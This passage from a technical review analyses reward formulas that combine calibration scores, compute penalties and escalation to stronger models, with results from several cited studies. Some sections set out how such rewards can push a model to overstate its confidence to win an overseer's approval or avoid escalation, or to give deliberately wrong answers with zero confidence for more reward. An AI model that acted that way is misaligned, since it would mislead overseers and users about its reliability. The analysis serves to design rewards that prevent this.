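or zero if this is negative. After 8,000 tokens, a model with p = 0.6 does best by stating 0.52. If p is below about 0.17, it does best by stating zero, and the charge disappears. Long attempts then cost nothing on the questions that the model will probably get wrong.

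These problems arise because the charge depends on q. If the program subtracts μK regardless of the confidence the model states, the charge doesn't affect the best report.

### Adding a compute charge to the Brier reward

With a separate charge, the reward is

R = αC − (q − C)² − μK

Before the charge, a model that reports honestly expects (α − 1)p + p². If thinking raises its success probability from p₀ to p₁, the expected reward rises by

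(p₁ − p₀)(α − 1 + p₀ + p₁)

The last factor contains p₀ and p₁, so the same gain in accuracy increases the reward more on questions where the model is already likely to succeed. The table compares a hard question, where thinking raises p from 0.1 to 0.4, with an easier one, where it raises p from 0.6 to 0.9.

| Reward | Charge for thinking | Value on the hard question | Value on the easier question | Thinks about |
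|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.30 | Both |
| Brier, α = 1 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.45 | Easier only |
| Brier, α = 2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Both |
| Brier, α = 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.75 | Both |

At α = 1, the weight RLCR uses, a penalty of 0.2 for thinking makes the controller stop working on the hard question but continue on the easier one, even though thinking adds 0.3 to accuracy on both. This happens because, as described earlier, at low confidence a correct answer earns little more reward than a wrong one.

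Raising α to 2 widens that gap, but it also makes accuracy worth more relative to compute, which would encourage thinking under any reward. In the last row, the charge doubles along with α to separate the two effects. The controller still thinks about both questions, although the margin on the hard one is only 0.05.

The calculation assumes that thinking leaves the model with a success probability of exactly p₁, but thinking often also shows the model whether it has succeeded. Suppose that at α = 1 the model always knows after thinking whether its answer is right. It then states a confidence of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and its expected reward is p₁. Thinking raises the expected reward by 0.39 on the hard question and 0.54 on the easier one, so a penalty of 0.2 for thinking no longer deters the model on either. The bias against hard questions should therefore be strongest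 where a model can't tell a solution from a failed attempt.

For the same reason, a check can have value under the Brier reward even if it never changes the answer. The earlier check on a draft with p = 0.6, which could raise p to 0.9 or lower it to 0.15, had no value without an error penalty. Under the Brier reward it is worth 0.135 at every α, because the model can state a more accurate confidence afterwards.

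A correct-only charge favours hard questions, which could help offset the bias, but it also lowers the reward for a correct answer, effectively reducing α by the size of the charge. At α = 1 and a charge of 0.2, a correct answer with zero confidence loses 0.2, while a wrong one loses nothing. A model that has finished thinking and finds p is below 0.2 would therefore earn more by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating zero confidence. To prevent this, α must be at least 1 plus the largest possible charge.

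All of this follows from the reward formula, assuming honest reports and a controller that maximises expected reward. A direct test would train the same model at α = 1 and α = 2 with the same compute charge, then compare how long it works on hard questions. The StartLux-Decision training runs, described below, offer related evidence but don't include that comparison.

### When the report decides what happens next

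So far, the model's stated confidence has affected only its score. In a working system, it often also determines whether the controller calls a stronger model, so the reward can favor one stated number over another for a second reason.

Suppose the system escalates whenever q is below 0.8 and each call deducts 0.04 from the reward, leaving aside for now what the stronger model would add. A model with p = 0.65 can report honestly and lose 0.04, or report 0.8 and avoid the deduction. Under the Brier score, the false report lowers the expected reward by (0.8 − 0.65)² = 0.0225, so overstating is better by 0.0175. At p = 0.55, the false report would lower it by 0.0625, so honesty is better. In general, overstating gives a higher expected reward whenever p is below the threshold by less than 0.2, the square root of 0.04.

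A charge of 0.04 equals only 800 tokens at the rate in the opening example, where a call to the stronger model was charged as 4,000 tokens, or 0.20. At a charge of 0.20, overstating confidence raises the expected reward when p is up to 0.45 below the threshold, so every draft with p above about 0.35 would clear a threshold of 0.8.

Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, prove the general version, which they call the Behavioral Perturbation Lemma. In their model, an agent states a confidence, an overseer approves or rejects the action on the basis of that number, and the agent earns its task reward only if the overseer approves. With a sharp threshold t, the agent overstates its confidence whenever

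stake > w(t − p)²

The stake is what the agent gains from approval, and w is the weight on the Brier score. With w = 1 and a stake of 0.04, the gap is again 0.2.

Increasing w narrows the gap. At w = 4, overstating increases the reward only within 0.1 of the threshold. But the weight on correctness must then also rise to at least 4, or the model can again gain reward from deliberate errors.

If the chance of approval rises smoothly with the report, the lemma implies that reports are too high by about the stake times the slope, divided by 2w. With a stake of 0.04, w = 1 and a slope of 2, the overstatement is about 0.04. This is smaller than the largest overstatement under a sharp threshold, but it affects every report in the range where the slope is positive.

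Small distortions are also hard to detect. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, about 150 answers with the same stated confidence are enough to detect an overstatement of 0.2 with a 5% chance of error in either direction. For an overstatement of 0.05, the bound is about 2,400 answers.

The trilemma follows quickly from the definitions. If the most useful action sometimes has a chance of success below the overseer's threshold, an agent cannot always choose that action, report its true chance of success and win approval. On such a task, an honest report leads to rejection. The agent can get approval by overstating its confidence or by choosing a safer, less useful action.

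#### Raising the threshold

An overseer who expects overstatement can set the threshold higher. If only actions with p of at least 0.7 are acceptable and the stake is 0.04, a threshold of 0.9 gives the right decisions. Agents with p between 0.7 and 0.9 then state exactly 0.9, while those below 0.7 would lose more by overstating that far than they would gain from approval. The overseer approves the right actions but can no longer tell whether p is 0.7 or 0.9.

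The method fails when the required p is too close to 1. With a stake of 0.04, no threshold can enforce a required p above 0.8, because the overseer would have to demand a confidence greater than 1. Lovén and colleagues prove these results for agents that all have the same stake and choose only what to report.

#### Evidence from selection

The experiment tested the incentive by choosing among sampled answers, without training the model. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and coding, up to 32 times each. The program calculated confidence from the average log-probability of the tokens, because the model's stated confidences were almost all 1.0. It then selected the answer with the highest sum of Brier reward and a bonus for clearing a threshold.

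With 32 samples, a bonus of four times the weight on the Brier score raised the average squared error by 0.113, or 41%, compared with selection without a bonus. On tasks where the model's accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, 66% of the answers selected with the bonus had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% of single samples, which involve no selection. Two other small models showed the same pattern.

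Since the program picked whichever answer scored highest, the result mainly confirms that the samples included answers with reported confidence just above the threshold. A model in training would have to discover such answers. With a sharp threshold, raising the reported confidence slightly only lowers the score unless it reaches the threshold, so a model that explores little could stay honest. Lovén and colleagues leave open whether gradient-based training produces the same pattern.

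#### What escalation adds

The incentive to overstate confidence can disappear if the reward credits the controller with the stronger model's answer. Suppose the stronger model is right 84% of the time and the reward still deducts 0.04 per call. Escalating then changes the expected reward for correctness, net of that deduction, by 0.84 − p − 0.04, which is positive exactly when p is below 0.80. If the threshold is also 0.80, escalation raises this reward for the same drafts that the system would escalate if the model reported its confidence honestly.

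A different problem is that the reward can then favor deliberately wrong drafts. Once the stronger model answers, the draft's own correctness no longer earns anything (α is zero), but the program may still score the draft's confidence. An honest draft with p = 0.7 earns 0.80 from the escalation and loses an average of 0.21 in the Brier score, leaving 0.59. A deliberately wrong draft with zero confidence earns the full 0.80. That is also more than the 0.72 earned by an honest draft with p = 0.85, which the system would keep.

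Developers can avoid both problems by training the confidence report with a reward that doesn't depend on the report's consequences. Lovén and colleagues propose a separate critic that states the confidence and is rewarded only for its accuracy. The critic's estimates still have to be good, because if they are off by a small typical amount σ, the share of wrong approvals grows with σ, while the average squared error grows only with σ². They also propose enforcing honest reports by outside means and passing tasks below the threshold to a competent delegate.

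### Scoring the effect of reasoning

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026) combines a proper scoring rule with a compute penalty in training. Its models choose among listed options, such as approving, denying or escalating a request, and give a probability for each. The AutoThink versions first give these probabilities without reasoning. If the highest is at least 0.9, the model answers immediately. Otherwise it reasons for up to 4,096 tokens, gives the probabilities again, and averages the two sets, with 75% of the weight on the second.

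The reward for a chain of reasoning is

R = S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 × max(0, K − B)

S is a proper score for the probabilities, K is the number of reasoning tokens and B is the number of tokens the model can use without penalty. The reward has no separate term for correctness. The model can't exploit this by giving a wrong answer with zero confidence, because S scores the probability of every listed option, including the right one.

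A frozen copy of the starting model produces both sets of probabilities during training. The trained model writes only the reasoning, so it can't raise its reward by changing the number used to decide whether to reason. The score before reasoning cancels within each group, as the equivalent term did for De Sabbata and colleagues, unless the group includes nearly empty chains, which receive a reward of zero. Zhuang and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation.

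They trained the 4-billion-parameter model with several budgets. The table's figures for accuracy, finished chains, length and calibration error come from 2,986 held-out questions, and the model reasoned about every one. The last column shows results on DecisionPivot, the team's own benchmark of decisions that often require explicit calculation. Most of its questions come in pairs that differ in one detail, and the model has to get both right.

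| Training | Accuracy | Finished chains | Mean tokens | Calibration error | DecisionPivot pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 74.4% | 89.5% | 1,140 | 0.090 | 60.4% |
| Budget of 512 | 74.6% | 99.7% | 511 | 0.063 | 52.9% |
| Budget of 2,048 | 74.3% | 99.3% | 677 | 0.081 | 59.2% |
| Budget of 3,072 | 74.8% | 99.3% | 722 | 0.081 | 59.9% |
| No length charge | 74.5% | 91.6% | 1,186 | 0.094 | 61.7% |

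The shortest budget gave the best calibration and the most finished chains, and held-out accuracy hardly changed, but it lowered pair accuracy on DecisionPivot by 7.5 points. A developer who looked only at the held-out questions would have chosen this budget, even though it harmed calculation the most.

The size of the compute penalty can explain the loss. Under the published formula, going from an even guess between two options to a certain, correct answer raises the score by about 0.22. With a budget of 512, a chain of 4,096 tokens incurs a penalty of 0.36, so it isn't worth writing even if it settles the question. With a budget of 3,072, the penalty for the same chain is only 0.10.

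Accuracy fell mainly on questions where the model had previously used long reasoning. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on DecisionPivot questions where the model had previously used fewer than 512 tokens, and fell by 5.9 points where it had used 2,048 to 4,095. A budget of 3,072 tokens reduced that drop to 4.2 points.

This fits the derivation that a proper score makes compute less worthwhile on hard questions. With two options and a Brier score, raising the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.6 increases an honest model's expected score by 0.02, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases it by 0.14. The score that Zhuang and colleagues use gives even more weight to high confidence. But a penalty that starts at a fixed length applies to long reasoning under any reward, including one for correctness alone, so the results don't show how much of the loss comes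 from the score.

The calibration benefit of short budgets is also smaller than it appears in the table. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities after training, using separate data, all five calibration errors fell to between 0.024 and 0.033, which removed most of the difference between the budgets.

The compute penalty improved the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy. Before reinforcement learning, 54% of its chains on the held-out questions failed to finish within the limit, often because the model repeated itself. After training with a budget of 3,072 tokens, 94% finished, the average length fell from 2,494 to 868 tokens, and DecisionPivot pair accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.9%. Accuracy rose 7.3 points on questions where the model had previously run out of tokens, but fell 3.4 points on those that had taken 2,048 to 4,095 tokens. The 27-billion-parameter model already finished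 97% of its chains, with an average of 313 tokens, and changed little.

In a further experiment, Zhuang and colleagues separated the effects of the two terms by replacing the score with random noise and keeping the length penalty. Nearly all chains still finished, so in these runs the length penalty was enough to teach the model to stop. Calibration improved only when the reward included a real measure of the predictions, and proper scores improved it more than accuracy alone.

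### Training confidence first

Two other systems leave compute out of the training reward. They train a model to state its confidence, then use that confidence to decide how much more computation to do.

#### Deciding when to stop sampling

Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling with Confidence*, have the model state a confidence from 1 to 10. The reward has three terms:

- A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0.
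- The model gains β if it is right with a confidence above 5 or wrong with a confidence of 5 or less, and loses β otherwise.
- The model gains a bonus for solving a question that the untrained model got wrong ten times out of ten, and loses the same amount for failing one that it got right every time.

The second term has a single threshold, so it rewards the model only for showing whether p is above or below one half, and a confidence of 6 earns as much as a 10. If β is above 0.5, it also encourages deliberate errors, because a wrong answer with low confidence then earns more than an honest attempt at a hard question. The third term counteracts this incentive on the hardest questions, where the Brier reward is lowest, by raising the reward for solving them.

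The table shows averages over a held-out part of the training collection and two public benchmarks, AGIEval and MMLU.

| Model | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Correctness only | 65.3% | 0.300 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Brier score only | 56.6% | 0.117 | 0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RLCR | 64.4% | 0.163 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Three terms | 64.5% | 0.107 | 0.70 |
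| Llama-3.2-3B | Correctness only | 48.9% | 0.380 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Brier score only | 23.3% | 0.081 | 0.67 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | RLCR | 46.7% | 0.112 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Three terms | 50.1% | 0.159 | 0.69 |

On Qwen, the three-term reward gave better calibration than RLCR at the same accuracy. On Llama, it gave higher accuracy but worse calibration, so neither reward is better overall. Using the Brier score alone as the reward cut Llama's accuracy to about half the untrained model's 43.9%, as would happen if the model had learned to give wrong answers with low confidence.

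The trained model then answers each question repeatedly. The program adds up the confidence behind each distinct answer and stops when the leading answer is far enough ahead of the second. If all the samples agree, the stopping score is 1 − 0.5^(s+1), where s is the sum of their confidences divided by 10. For example, reaching a stopping threshold of 0.95 takes four matching answers if each has a confidence of 9, but 12 if each has a confidence of 3. Yang and colleagues report higher accuracy than majority voting with a sampling budget up to 12.33 times smaller, though the typical saving matters more for a developer's costs.

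Using a model's confidence ratings to choose among answers can make the ratings less reliable, even if the model has no incentive to overstate them. Choosing the highest rating favours answers that the model happened to overrate. When Zhuang and colleagues used their 9-billion-parameter model to judge other models' answers, 92% of those it rated at 80–90% confidence were correct. That share fell to 78% when they kept only the highest-rated of 32 answers to each question.

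#### Deciding when to call a larger model

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, built a cascade called COREA. Qwen2.5-7B answers first and states a confidence, and the system passes the question to Qwen2.5-32B if that confidence is too low. The small model's training reward is

R = C + format − |q − s|

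The format term rewards a well-structured response, and s is the share of the eight responses in the group that are correct. Comparing q with s gives every response to a question the same target, whether the response is right or wrong, so a single deliberate error gains almost nothing. But the model learns to judge how hard a question is for it, and has little incentive to notice when a particular answer is wrong.

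This reward would also treat hard questions more evenly if a developer added a compute penalty. Sampling eight responses gives a fairly good estimate of p, so an honest model loses less reward on uncertain questions than under the Brier score. Raising p from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase the expected reward by about 0.25, and raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 would add about 0.35, compared with 0.15 and 0.45 under the Brier reward at α = 1. If either improvement incurred a compute penalty of 0.2, both would still be worthwhile under this reward, but only the second would be under the Brier reward. These figures are also derived, not measured, because Zhang and colleagues trained without a compute penalty.

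Across six test sets, the small model trained with the group-based term reached 67.8% accuracy with a calibration error of 0.12. Accuracy was 67.5% with the Brier reward and 66.9% with correctness alone, and the calibration errors were 0.17 and 0.30. The AUROC was 0.72 with either confidence reward and 0.50 with correctness alone. A squared version of the group-based term should in theory be at least as good, but it had a calibration error of 0.31. Zhang and colleagues suspect unstable training was the cause, so small differences between these rewards may not be meaningful.

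For the full system, they set the threshold at the large model's own accuracy and measured compute in tokens, weighted by model size. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the expected accuracy of a system that uses the same average compute but sends a random share of questions to the trained small model and the rest straight to the large one.

| Test questions | Large model alone | COREA | Change in cost | Random split at the same cost |
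|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath, as in training | 69.0% | 67.5% | −6.7% | 67.9% |
| Other mathematics | 79.6% | 77.9% | −21.5% | 77.4% |
| Science and common sense | 71.4% | 69.7% | −16.8% | 69.9% |

COREA lost less than 2 points of accuracy on each set, but a random split would have done about as well. The cascade runs the small model on every question, then runs the large model on the 36–60% that the small one passes on. Training for confidence also made the small model's answers longer, and on the DeepMath questions each answer cost 50% more than one from a small model trained for correctness alone. The large model has fewer than five times as many parameters as the small one, and the trade-off would improve with a larger gap in price between them.

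The threshold also made the cascade look worse than necessary. Escalating whenever the small model is less likely to be right than the large one doesn't account for the cost of calling the large model. When Zhang and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0.69 to 0.4 on the DeepMath questions, cost fell by a further 14% and accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, to 66.9%. A random split at that cost would reach about 65.7%, so the small model's confidence does help select which questions to escalate at the lower threshold.

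## Choosing the constants, in training or at run time

A developer who knows how much errors, refusals and computation each matter can calculate the constants that balance them. Otherwise, the developer has to find the constants by trial and error, or set a budget and have training adjust the constants to meet it. Some systems instead adjust the trade-off at run time, without changing the trained model.

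### Prices from real costs

Suppose a company uses a model to answer customers' questions. If the model abstains, an employee answers instead, which costs $4. A wrong answer costs $12, including $4 for an employee to sort it out and $8 in refunds and lost goodwill. Compared with abstaining, a correct answer therefore saves $4 and a wrong one loses $8. Dividing both by 4 gives a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, so λ = 2 and the answer threshold is 0.67.

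The same method gives the compute price, μ. If 1,000 tokens cost $0.002, that expense lowers the reward by only 0.0005. But generating them at 50 tokens per second takes 20 seconds, and if the company values a minute of a customer's time at $0.30, the delay costs another $0.10. The total price μ is then 0.102/4, or about 0.026 per thousand tokens, nearly all of it from the delay.

The correctness weight α, which real costs don't determine in the same way, has to be high enough to rule out deliberate errors. The constants λ and μ then have to rise in proportion to α to keep the same exchange rates.

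Often the developer knows the limit on compute but not what penalty to set per unit of compute, for example because the company owns a fixed number of processors. The usual approach is to train models with several penalties and keep the one whose compute use fits the limit. This can fail because compute use may jump from far above the limit to far below it as the penalty increases.

### Why a small change in price can cause a large jump

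Suppose training can produce three policies. The brief one gets 60% of questions right with an average of 1,000 tokens, the medium one 70% with 4,000, and the long one 84% with 7,000. With a reward of C − μK, their average rewards are:

| μ per thousand tokens | Brief | Medium | Long | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.63 | Long |
| 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 | Brief or long |
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.49 | Brief |

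The medium policy is never the best, because it beats the brief one only when μ is below 0.033 and the long one only when μ is above 0.047. As μ passes 0.04, average use drops from 7,000 tokens to 1,000.

This happens because the medium policy lies below the straight line between the other two, which reaches 72% at 4,000 tokens. A system that picked the brief or the long policy at random for each question could get more answers right than the medium policy with the same average number of tokens. Losing the medium policy matters only if mixing is unacceptable, for instance because every answer has to arrive within 5,000 tokens. If the medium policy got 73% right, it would be the best choice for token penalties between 0.037 and 0.043, but a developer who tried only 0.03 and 0.05 would miss it.

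A jump this large can happen only if the controller treats all questions the same way. If it can distinguish between questions, it changes its behavior at a different compute penalty for each one, so average compute use changes gradually.

#### Router-R1

Zhang, Feng and You (2025), in *Router-R1*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that can reason, consult any of six larger models up to four times, and then answer. Apart from a term for format, the reward is

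R = (1 − w)C + wS

S is a score between 0 and 1 that is highest for the cheapest calls, and w is the cost coefficient. The weight on compute relative to correctness is w/(1 − w), so equal steps in w change it by unequal amounts. The table averages their results over four sets of factual questions.

| w | w/(1 − w) | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 39.0% | 134.6 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 38.9% | 116.0 |
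| 0.7 | 2.3 | 27.2% | 27.0 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 25.8% | 25.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 22.9% | 5.7 |

Between 0.6 and 0.7, the cost falls by 77% and accuracy by 12 points, while the next step changes little, though Zhang and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as gradual. A developer who wanted a cost of about 70 could randomly send half of the questions to the router trained at 0.6 and the other half to the one trained at 0.7, and would get about 33% right.

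The router trained at 0.7 is a poor choice in any case. Always asking the largest model in the pool got 30% right on the same four sets at a cost of 19.5.

The cost score may have sharpened the jump. The program takes the square root of each call's cost and scales it between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the last 1,000 values. If recent costs run from 4 to 400, the roots run from 2 to 20, and cutting a cost from 36 to 16 improves S by 2/18, or 0.11. Once the router has reduced its spending and recent costs run from 4 to 64, the same cut improves S by 2/6, or 0.33. The same saving therefore improves S more as spending falls, which would push a router that has begun to cut costs to cut them further. Zhang and colleagues did not test this.

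#### A student project on pacing

*Interoception*, a 2026 Stanford student project by Singh, found a similar gap when the scarce resource was time. The model, Qwen3-4B, had to combine given numbers into a sum that reached a target, within a limit of 1 to 40 seconds. A simulated clock converted tokens into seconds, and the prompt showed how much time remained.

The reward was C + wf. The time score f is 1 if the model answers within the time limit; otherwise, it is the limit divided by the time taken. Singh measured pacing by the correlation between the time limit and when the model answered.

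| Training | Accuracy | Problems answered | Correlation with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 100% | 0.79 |
| Correctness only | 55% | 58% | −0.01 |
| w = 0.10 | 39% | 52% | −0.09 |
| w = 0.15 | 50% | 58% | −0.06 |
| w = 0.30 | 17% | 100% | 0.90 |

The model already paced itself well before training. Training with weights up to 0.15 made it more accurate, but it did not keep to the limit. Training with a weight of 0.30 made it keep to the limit but barely improved its accuracy.

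The reward alone can't explain the last row. At w = 0.30, a model with 17% accuracy gets an average reward of at most 0.17 + 0.30 = 0.47. The model trained at 0.15 would average at least 0.50 under the same reward, even with a time score of zero. So training at 0.30 settled on a policy that scored worse than one the same model could reach. This gap seems to come from training getting stuck, unlike the gap in the example with three policies, which comes from the policies available.

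Singh ran each setting once, so chance may also have affected the results. In three further runs with w = 0.30 and a different time score, two models kept to the limit and one did not. Singh attributed the exception to chance because it had the middle of the three settings.

Singh also continued training the model that paced well, for correctness alone, with an anchor to hold it near its starting point. Accuracy rose to between 25% and 35%, but the pacing disappeared at every anchor strength tested.

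### Setting a budget and adjusting the price

Instead of choosing μ, a developer can choose a budget B for average compute and let training find the price. After each round, the program compares average use K̄ with the budget and updates the price:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(K̄ − B))

η controls how fast the price moves. Spending above the budget raises the price, and spending below it lowers the price. Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens, μ starts at 0.020 per thousand and η is 0.005. If the model uses 6,000 tokens on average in the first round, μ rises by 0.005 × 2 to 0.030. If use then falls to 3,400 tokens, μ drops by 0.005 × 0.6 to 0.027.

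Once the token penalty settles, the developer can use it to estimate how much a slightly larger budget would raise the reward. At a penalty of 0.027 per thousand tokens, another thousand tokens per question would add about 0.027 to the reward before the penalty is subtracted. For the company above, that gain is worth about $0.108, and the extra tokens and delay cost $0.102, so the budget is about right.

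A budget doesn't remove the jumps between policies. Suppose the budget is 4,000 tokens and the compute penalty starts at 0.035. Of the three policies above, the long one is then best and uses 7,000 tokens, so the penalty rises to 0.050. At that penalty the brief policy is best and uses 1,000 tokens, so the penalty returns to 0.035. Use averages 4,000 tokens over many rounds, but any single model the developer saves uses either 7,000 or 1,000. To average 4,000, the developer would have to keep both models and choose between them at random.

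The same rule can set the error penalty λ from a limit on the error rate. Both λ and the compute penalty μ must affect the training update to work. GRPO's normalisation can cancel μ when all answers in a group are correct, and λ when the model rarely answers.

#### The sampling controller

Dai and colleagues use this theory to justify the reward for their small sampling controller. They prove that if the penalties per sample and per round are fixed, maximising the reward is equivalent to maximising agreement with the full vote under limits on samples and rounds. They leave setting those limits and updating the penalties to future work.

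In the main experiments, each sample subtracts 0.0075 from the reward, and there is no penalty for a round. Matching the full vote adds 1 and missing it subtracts 1, so another sample is worth drawing if it raises the chance of a match by more than 0.375 percentage points. The table compares the controller with two older rules. Adaptive Self-Consistency draws one answer at a time until the leading answer is likely enough to win, and Early-Stopping Self-Consistency draws batches of five until all the answers in a batch agree.

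| Model | Adaptive: samples, rounds | Early-stopping: samples, rounds | Controller: samples, rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 24.8, 24.8 | 29.8, 5.9 | 19.9, 5.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 18.9, 18.9 | 23.7, 4.7 | 13.0, 3.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.3, 15.3 | 20.3, 4.1 | 10.9, 2.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 21.7, 21.7 | 26.7, 5.3 | 17.4, 6.9 |

Every method's average accuracy was within 0.4 points of a vote over 32 answers. Some of the controller's saving in samples comes from the adaptive rule's cautious default setting. When Dai and colleagues varied the settings of both, the controller was only slightly better for the same number of samples.

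The low number of rounds is harder to explain. With no penalty on rounds, drawing one answer at a time can't lower the best achievable reward, because the controller can stop as soon as it has enough answers. The reward therefore didn't favor drawing several at once. A developer who cares about delay should set the penalty per round above zero and not rely on this result.

Dai and colleagues also trained the controller on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy with Qwen3-4B fell from 54.6% to 53.7%, and the number of samples rose from 10.9 to 17.0. The controller can't distinguish a correct majority answer from a wrong one, so the true labels add noise to its training.

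### Tying the price to accuracy

A developer may prefer to protect accuracy and save whatever compute that allows. Su and Cardie (2025), in *Thinking Fast and Right*, use the reward C − μK and update the price according to accuracy:

μ ← max(0, μ + η(accuracy − reference))

The reference is the model's accuracy before training, which they estimated at 0.62 from one batch. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B with GRPO for 420 steps, starting with μ and η both at 0.001. The printed starting penalty per token is extreme, because saving 1,000 tokens raises the reward as much as a correct answer does.

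The weight on the length penalty rose for about 50 steps, fell to zero by about step 100 and stayed near zero. The method therefore penalizes length strongly for a short time, until accuracy suffers, and then continues training with almost no penalty. Average length on the training problems fell from about 5,000 tokens to between 1,500 and 2,000. On the test sets, the model used over 50% fewer tokens and lost less than 4 points of accuracy. A model trained with a constant penalty weight collapsed after about 100 steps, although a lower constant weight might have prevented this.

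The new constants can also cause a collapse. With η = 0.0001, accuracy 10 points below the reference would need 100 steps to bring the penalty weight from 0.001 to zero, compared with 10 steps at η = 0.001. In the run with η = 0.0001, the weight fell too slowly and the answers became far too short. The same happened when Su and Cardie set the reference to 0.5, because the weight kept rising until about step 120. With a reference of 0.7, the weight reached zero within ten steps and the answers stayed long. As a rule of thumb, they suggest letting the weight fall to zero within about ten steps of a drop in accuracy.

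*ACOER*'s adaptive weight responds similarly to accuracy over the whole training set. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) avoids the lag by setting the length penalty separately for each group of answers. The penalty is zero if the share of correct answers is below a threshold. Above the threshold, it grows with that share and depends on how much longer an answer is than the shortest correct one in the group.

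### Changing the price at run time

Each of these methods fixes the trade-off when training ends. He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *CodeRescue*, leave the price adjustable. Their system first gives a programming problem to a cheap model, GPT-5.4-nano. If the program fails its tests, a router decides whether the cheap model should repair the code or start afresh, or whether to call the stronger GPT-5.4. The router is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model that He and colleagues trained on 4,656 failures to predict the cheapest action that works. At run time, the system picks the action with the highest value of

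score − μ × cost

Raising μ never makes the system choose a more expensive action for the same problem. The table gives results on 360 test failures, with costs in thousandths of a dollar.

| Policy | Solved | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 27.5% | 1.24 |
| Always start afresh | 45.3% | 1.59 |
| Always call GPT-5.4 | 68.6% | 7.22 |
| Router, tight budget | 48.6% | 1.43 |
| Router, medium budget | 71.7% | 2.56 |
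| Router, μ = 0 | 81.7% | 5.51 |

At the medium budget, the router solved slightly more problems than GPT-5.4 alone for 35% of the cost. A cascade that chose only between cheap recovery and GPT-5.4 solved 63.6% at a similar cost. The router scores each failure separately, so different problems switch at different prices. This gives the developer useful settings between the extremes.

These solve rates seem to cover only failures that at least one of the three actions could fix. About half of the original 27,300 problems needed no recovery, and about 30% could not be fixed by any of the three actions. The remaining 20% is about the size of the training and test data combined. In use, around 60% of failures would then be unfixable, and the router has not been trained on such cases or trained to give up on them.

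The advantage also depends on the models. In a smaller test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, the router at μ = 0 solved 79.5% of failures at a cost of 34.9, while always repairing with the cheap model solved 76.0% at a cost of 25.9.

#### What the cost guarantee covers

To choose μ for a budget B, He and colleagues record the cost of each action on n further failures. They then take the smallest μ for which

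(n × average cost + highest possible cost)/(n + 1) ≤ B

The extra term allows for the worst case on the next problem. With n = 360, an average cost of 2.40 and a maximum cost of 40, the left side is 2.50. The rule guarantees an expected cost of at most B if future failures resemble the recorded ones (formally, if they are exchangeable). This expectation also averages over which failures the developer recorded, so the expected cost after one particular calibration can still exceed B.

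Nothing guarantees what share of problems the router will solve. On the medium and very hard levels of TACO, a set of competitive programming problems, cheaper settings of the router solved more problems than the most expensive one. He and colleagues explain that the strong model was no more reliable than the cheap one at the medium level, and that neither was reliable at the very hard level. The calibration rule uses only cost and picks the lowest μ the budget allows, so with a generous budget it would select the expensive setting even where that setting solves fewer problems. This contradicts their claim that the calibration identifies such cases. The developer has to check the solve rate separately for each kind of problem.

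### Stopping early with a limit on errors

The same idea can be used to decide when a model should stop reasoning. *Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds on the model's confidence. If confidence passes the upper threshold, the model stops and answers. If it falls below the lower one, the model stops because the problem looks too hard. The lower threshold rises as reasoning continues, so the model also has to stop if its confidence grows too slowly. A constant lower threshold would stop the model only if its confidence dropped.

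The developer states how much risk is acceptable, and the program sets the thresholds from questions with known answers. There are two kinds of risk:

- At the upper threshold, the loss is 1 if the model stops with a wrong answer and 0 otherwise.
- At the lower threshold, the loss is the share of the remaining steps, including the current one, at which the model would have had the right answer. If it stops at step 4 of 10 and would have been right only at steps 9 and 10, the loss is 2/7, or 0.29.

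Among thresholds that meet the risk limit, the program picks the one that wastes the least reasoning. Wang and colleagues report that using both thresholds saves compute while staying within the limit, and that the best confidence signal depends on the limit.

The limit at the upper threshold is a percentage of all questions, including those that never reach the threshold. With a limit of 5%, 50 of 1,000 questions may end in a confident error. If only 400 questions reach the upper threshold, up to 12.5% of those answers can be wrong. A developer who wants 95% accuracy on the answers given would need a stricter limit.

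In *Knowing When to Quit*, the threshold for abandoning an answer partway applies to expected reward, not confidence. With λ = 2 and μ = 0.0255 per thousand tokens, as in the customer-service example, a finished draft is worth giving when p is above 0.67. If the model still has 4,000 tokens to write, they will lower the reward by 0.10, so it should quit unless it expects a final p above about 0.70. The exact threshold is slightly lower because the model can still abstain later. The threshold also falls as the model approaches the end, because fewer tokens remain. The developer can change λ and μ at any time if the system predicts correctness and remaining length separately, but a predictor trained directly on the reward has the old constants built in.

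#### When a learned rule beats a fixed limit

In *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) compared a learned stopping rule with a much simpler fixed token limit on 15 combinations of models and benchmarks. The learned rule was a small classifier that reads provisional answers. The researchers held both methods to the same limit on lost questions, meaning questions the model would have answered correctly if it had finished reasoning.

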